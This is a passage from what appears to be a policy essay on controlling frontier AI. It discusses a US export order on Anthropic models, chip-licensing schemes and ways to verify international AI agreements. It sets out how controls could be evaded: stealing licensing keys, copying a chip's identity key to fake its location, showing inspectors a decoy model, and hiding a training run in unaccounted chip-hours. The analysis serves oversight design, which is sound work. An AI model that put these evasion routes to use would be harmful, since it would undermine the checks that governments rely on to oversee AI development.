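The government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had found it. Anthropic replied that a demonstration of the technique had found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic promised in return to work with the government on standards for future models.

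National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known time the US has used export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. The legal theory was also new. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce treated providing access to a model as an export, even though customers never receive the weights.

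The government's order shut off two of the world's most capable models in an evening because Anthropic obeyed it. The order controlled neither keys nor chips. The government held no key share, the weights stayed with Anthropic, and the chips could run other models. The order wouldn't have physically stopped executives who chose to ignore it, and on its face it left Anthropic's American employees free to use the models.

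### Chips that need signed permission

Export rules have a similar limit. A chip in Malaysia works equally well for a licensed customer and an unlicensed one, so the rules rely on people to refuse. Some researchers want to build the refusal into the chip. Petrie's off-switch circuits, described earlier, are one version. In general, such a system would work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity key of its own and the public key of a licensing authority.
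2. The chip sends the authority its serial number and a fresh random number.
3. The authority signs a licence containing both numbers and a limit, such as two weeks or a certain number of operations.
4. The chip checks the signature and starts work. When it reaches the limit, it stops until it gets a new licence.

This turns control of computing power into a key-management problem. Someone who stole the authority's signing key could license every chip in the world, and destroying the key could eventually stop them all. The key would need the same protection as the internet's root key.

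The holders would also have to be punctual. Suppose a 3-of-5 group signs one batch of licences a week, and each licence lasts a week. At the 0.86% chance of a missed quorum calculated earlier, there is a 36% chance that all the chips stop at least once a year. If each licence lasts two weeks, the chips stop only when the group fails twice in a row, and the yearly risk falls to about 0.4%. (This assumes that one week's failure doesn't make the next more likely.)

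But with two-week licences, someone who seized the 20,000 chips in the earlier example could do almost 10²⁵ operations before the licences expired, nearly ten times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for a whole training run. A licence for a set number of operations would be safer than one that limits only time.

A simple licence doesn't control what the chip computes. A stricter design could restrict the chip to models the authority had signed. This would hinder the thief in the first case, because the chip wouldn't run stolen weights that the thief had altered or that the authority had never approved for that site. But the thief could still use older chips without the feature, and millions of those already exist.

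*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a way to add such controls to existing chips. A separate secure processor would sit beside each AI chip, record what is in the chip's memory and restrict which other chips it can communicate with. Opening the enclosure would destroy the chip. The report estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, but describes most verification methods as far from ready.

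A chip's identity key could also help show where the chip is. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server receives a signed reply two milliseconds after sending a question, whatever signed the reply is within 300 kilometres. But a smuggler who extracted the key could leave a copy on a cheap computer near the server and take the chip anywhere.

### Why inspectors need secure weights

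Countries that agreed to limit how they use AI would want to check on each other. To enforce a rule about running a model, inspectors can watch just two data centres if those are known to hold the only copies, but if the weights have leaked, they must watch every site with enough chips to run the model. This is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and monitoring that centre closely.

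Secure weights also help inspectors test the right model. A country could show them a harmless model and secretly use a more dangerous one. To prevent this, both sides could approve a testing program and run it in an enclave, which would record a hash of the weights it tested. That hash should match the hash of the model in everyday use. The inspectors would never see the weights, so the country wouldn't have to trust them with a copy. Today's chips may not be secure enough to stop a powerful state from cheating.

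A limit on data connections could hinder both the theft of weights and joint training across groups of chips. The report proposes groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. The slow links can carry text but not the large updates that groups must exchange to train one model together. For a model with a trillion parameters, one uncompressed update is about as large as the weights themselves, so sending it at one gigabit per second takes over four hours. Training can require many thousands of these exchanges, so it would take years, although better methods for training across distant sites could reduce the amount of data. A thief needs only one such transfer, so a limit low enough to stop joint training can be far too high to prevent theft. A limit of one megabit per second would hinder both.

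Securing a model's weights doesn't show whether a country is secretly training a new one. Inspectors would have to account for how the chips are used to find that out. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm how 6.9 million of those were used, the other 300,000 are enough for 4.3 × 10²³ operations. Over three months, leaving 4% of chip-hours unaccounted for would be enough to hide a training run above the limit of 10²⁴ operations.

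### Who gains power over everyone else?

The main political objection to controlling keys or chips is that it gives a few people power over a technology that everyone may come to depend on. Those who hold the keys decide who can use the best models, while those who control the chips decide who can build their own. Gomes notes that only 30 countries have public cloud regions with GPUs, and that the US and China have almost as many of these regions as all other countries together. Restricting access to models would make other countries more dependent on foreign companies and could push users towards unsupervised suppliers.

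The Fable order gives this objection some force, because one government cut off foreign users overnight without publishing its reasons. It also affected OpenAI, which limited the release of its next model to government-approved partners at the White House's request and said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

Gomes proposes to keep publishing weights but put safeguards in the chips, under an international body similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites. This would widen access to models, but it would also shift power to whoever controls the safeguards, because a country that could download any model would still need their permission to run it.

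Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would create some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think the current race creates more. That may be true, but it would do little to reassure other countries, since the council in charge would initially have two members, the US and China.

Dividing control is a better reply, though it suits weight keys better than chip licences. A developer's leaders can already use its weights as they like, so splitting the key among outsiders takes power away from them. A chip licence, by contrast, creates a new power to switch off other people's computers. Splitting the licensing key among several countries would make that power harder to abuse, but wouldn't remove it.

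Licensing only very large projects would leave most people alone, provided the limit is high enough. Scher and colleagues would require approval at 10²² operations. At the speed assumed above, a single H100 reaches that level in 289 days, and a university lab with eight would reach it in 36. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they expect governments to negotiate the numbers.
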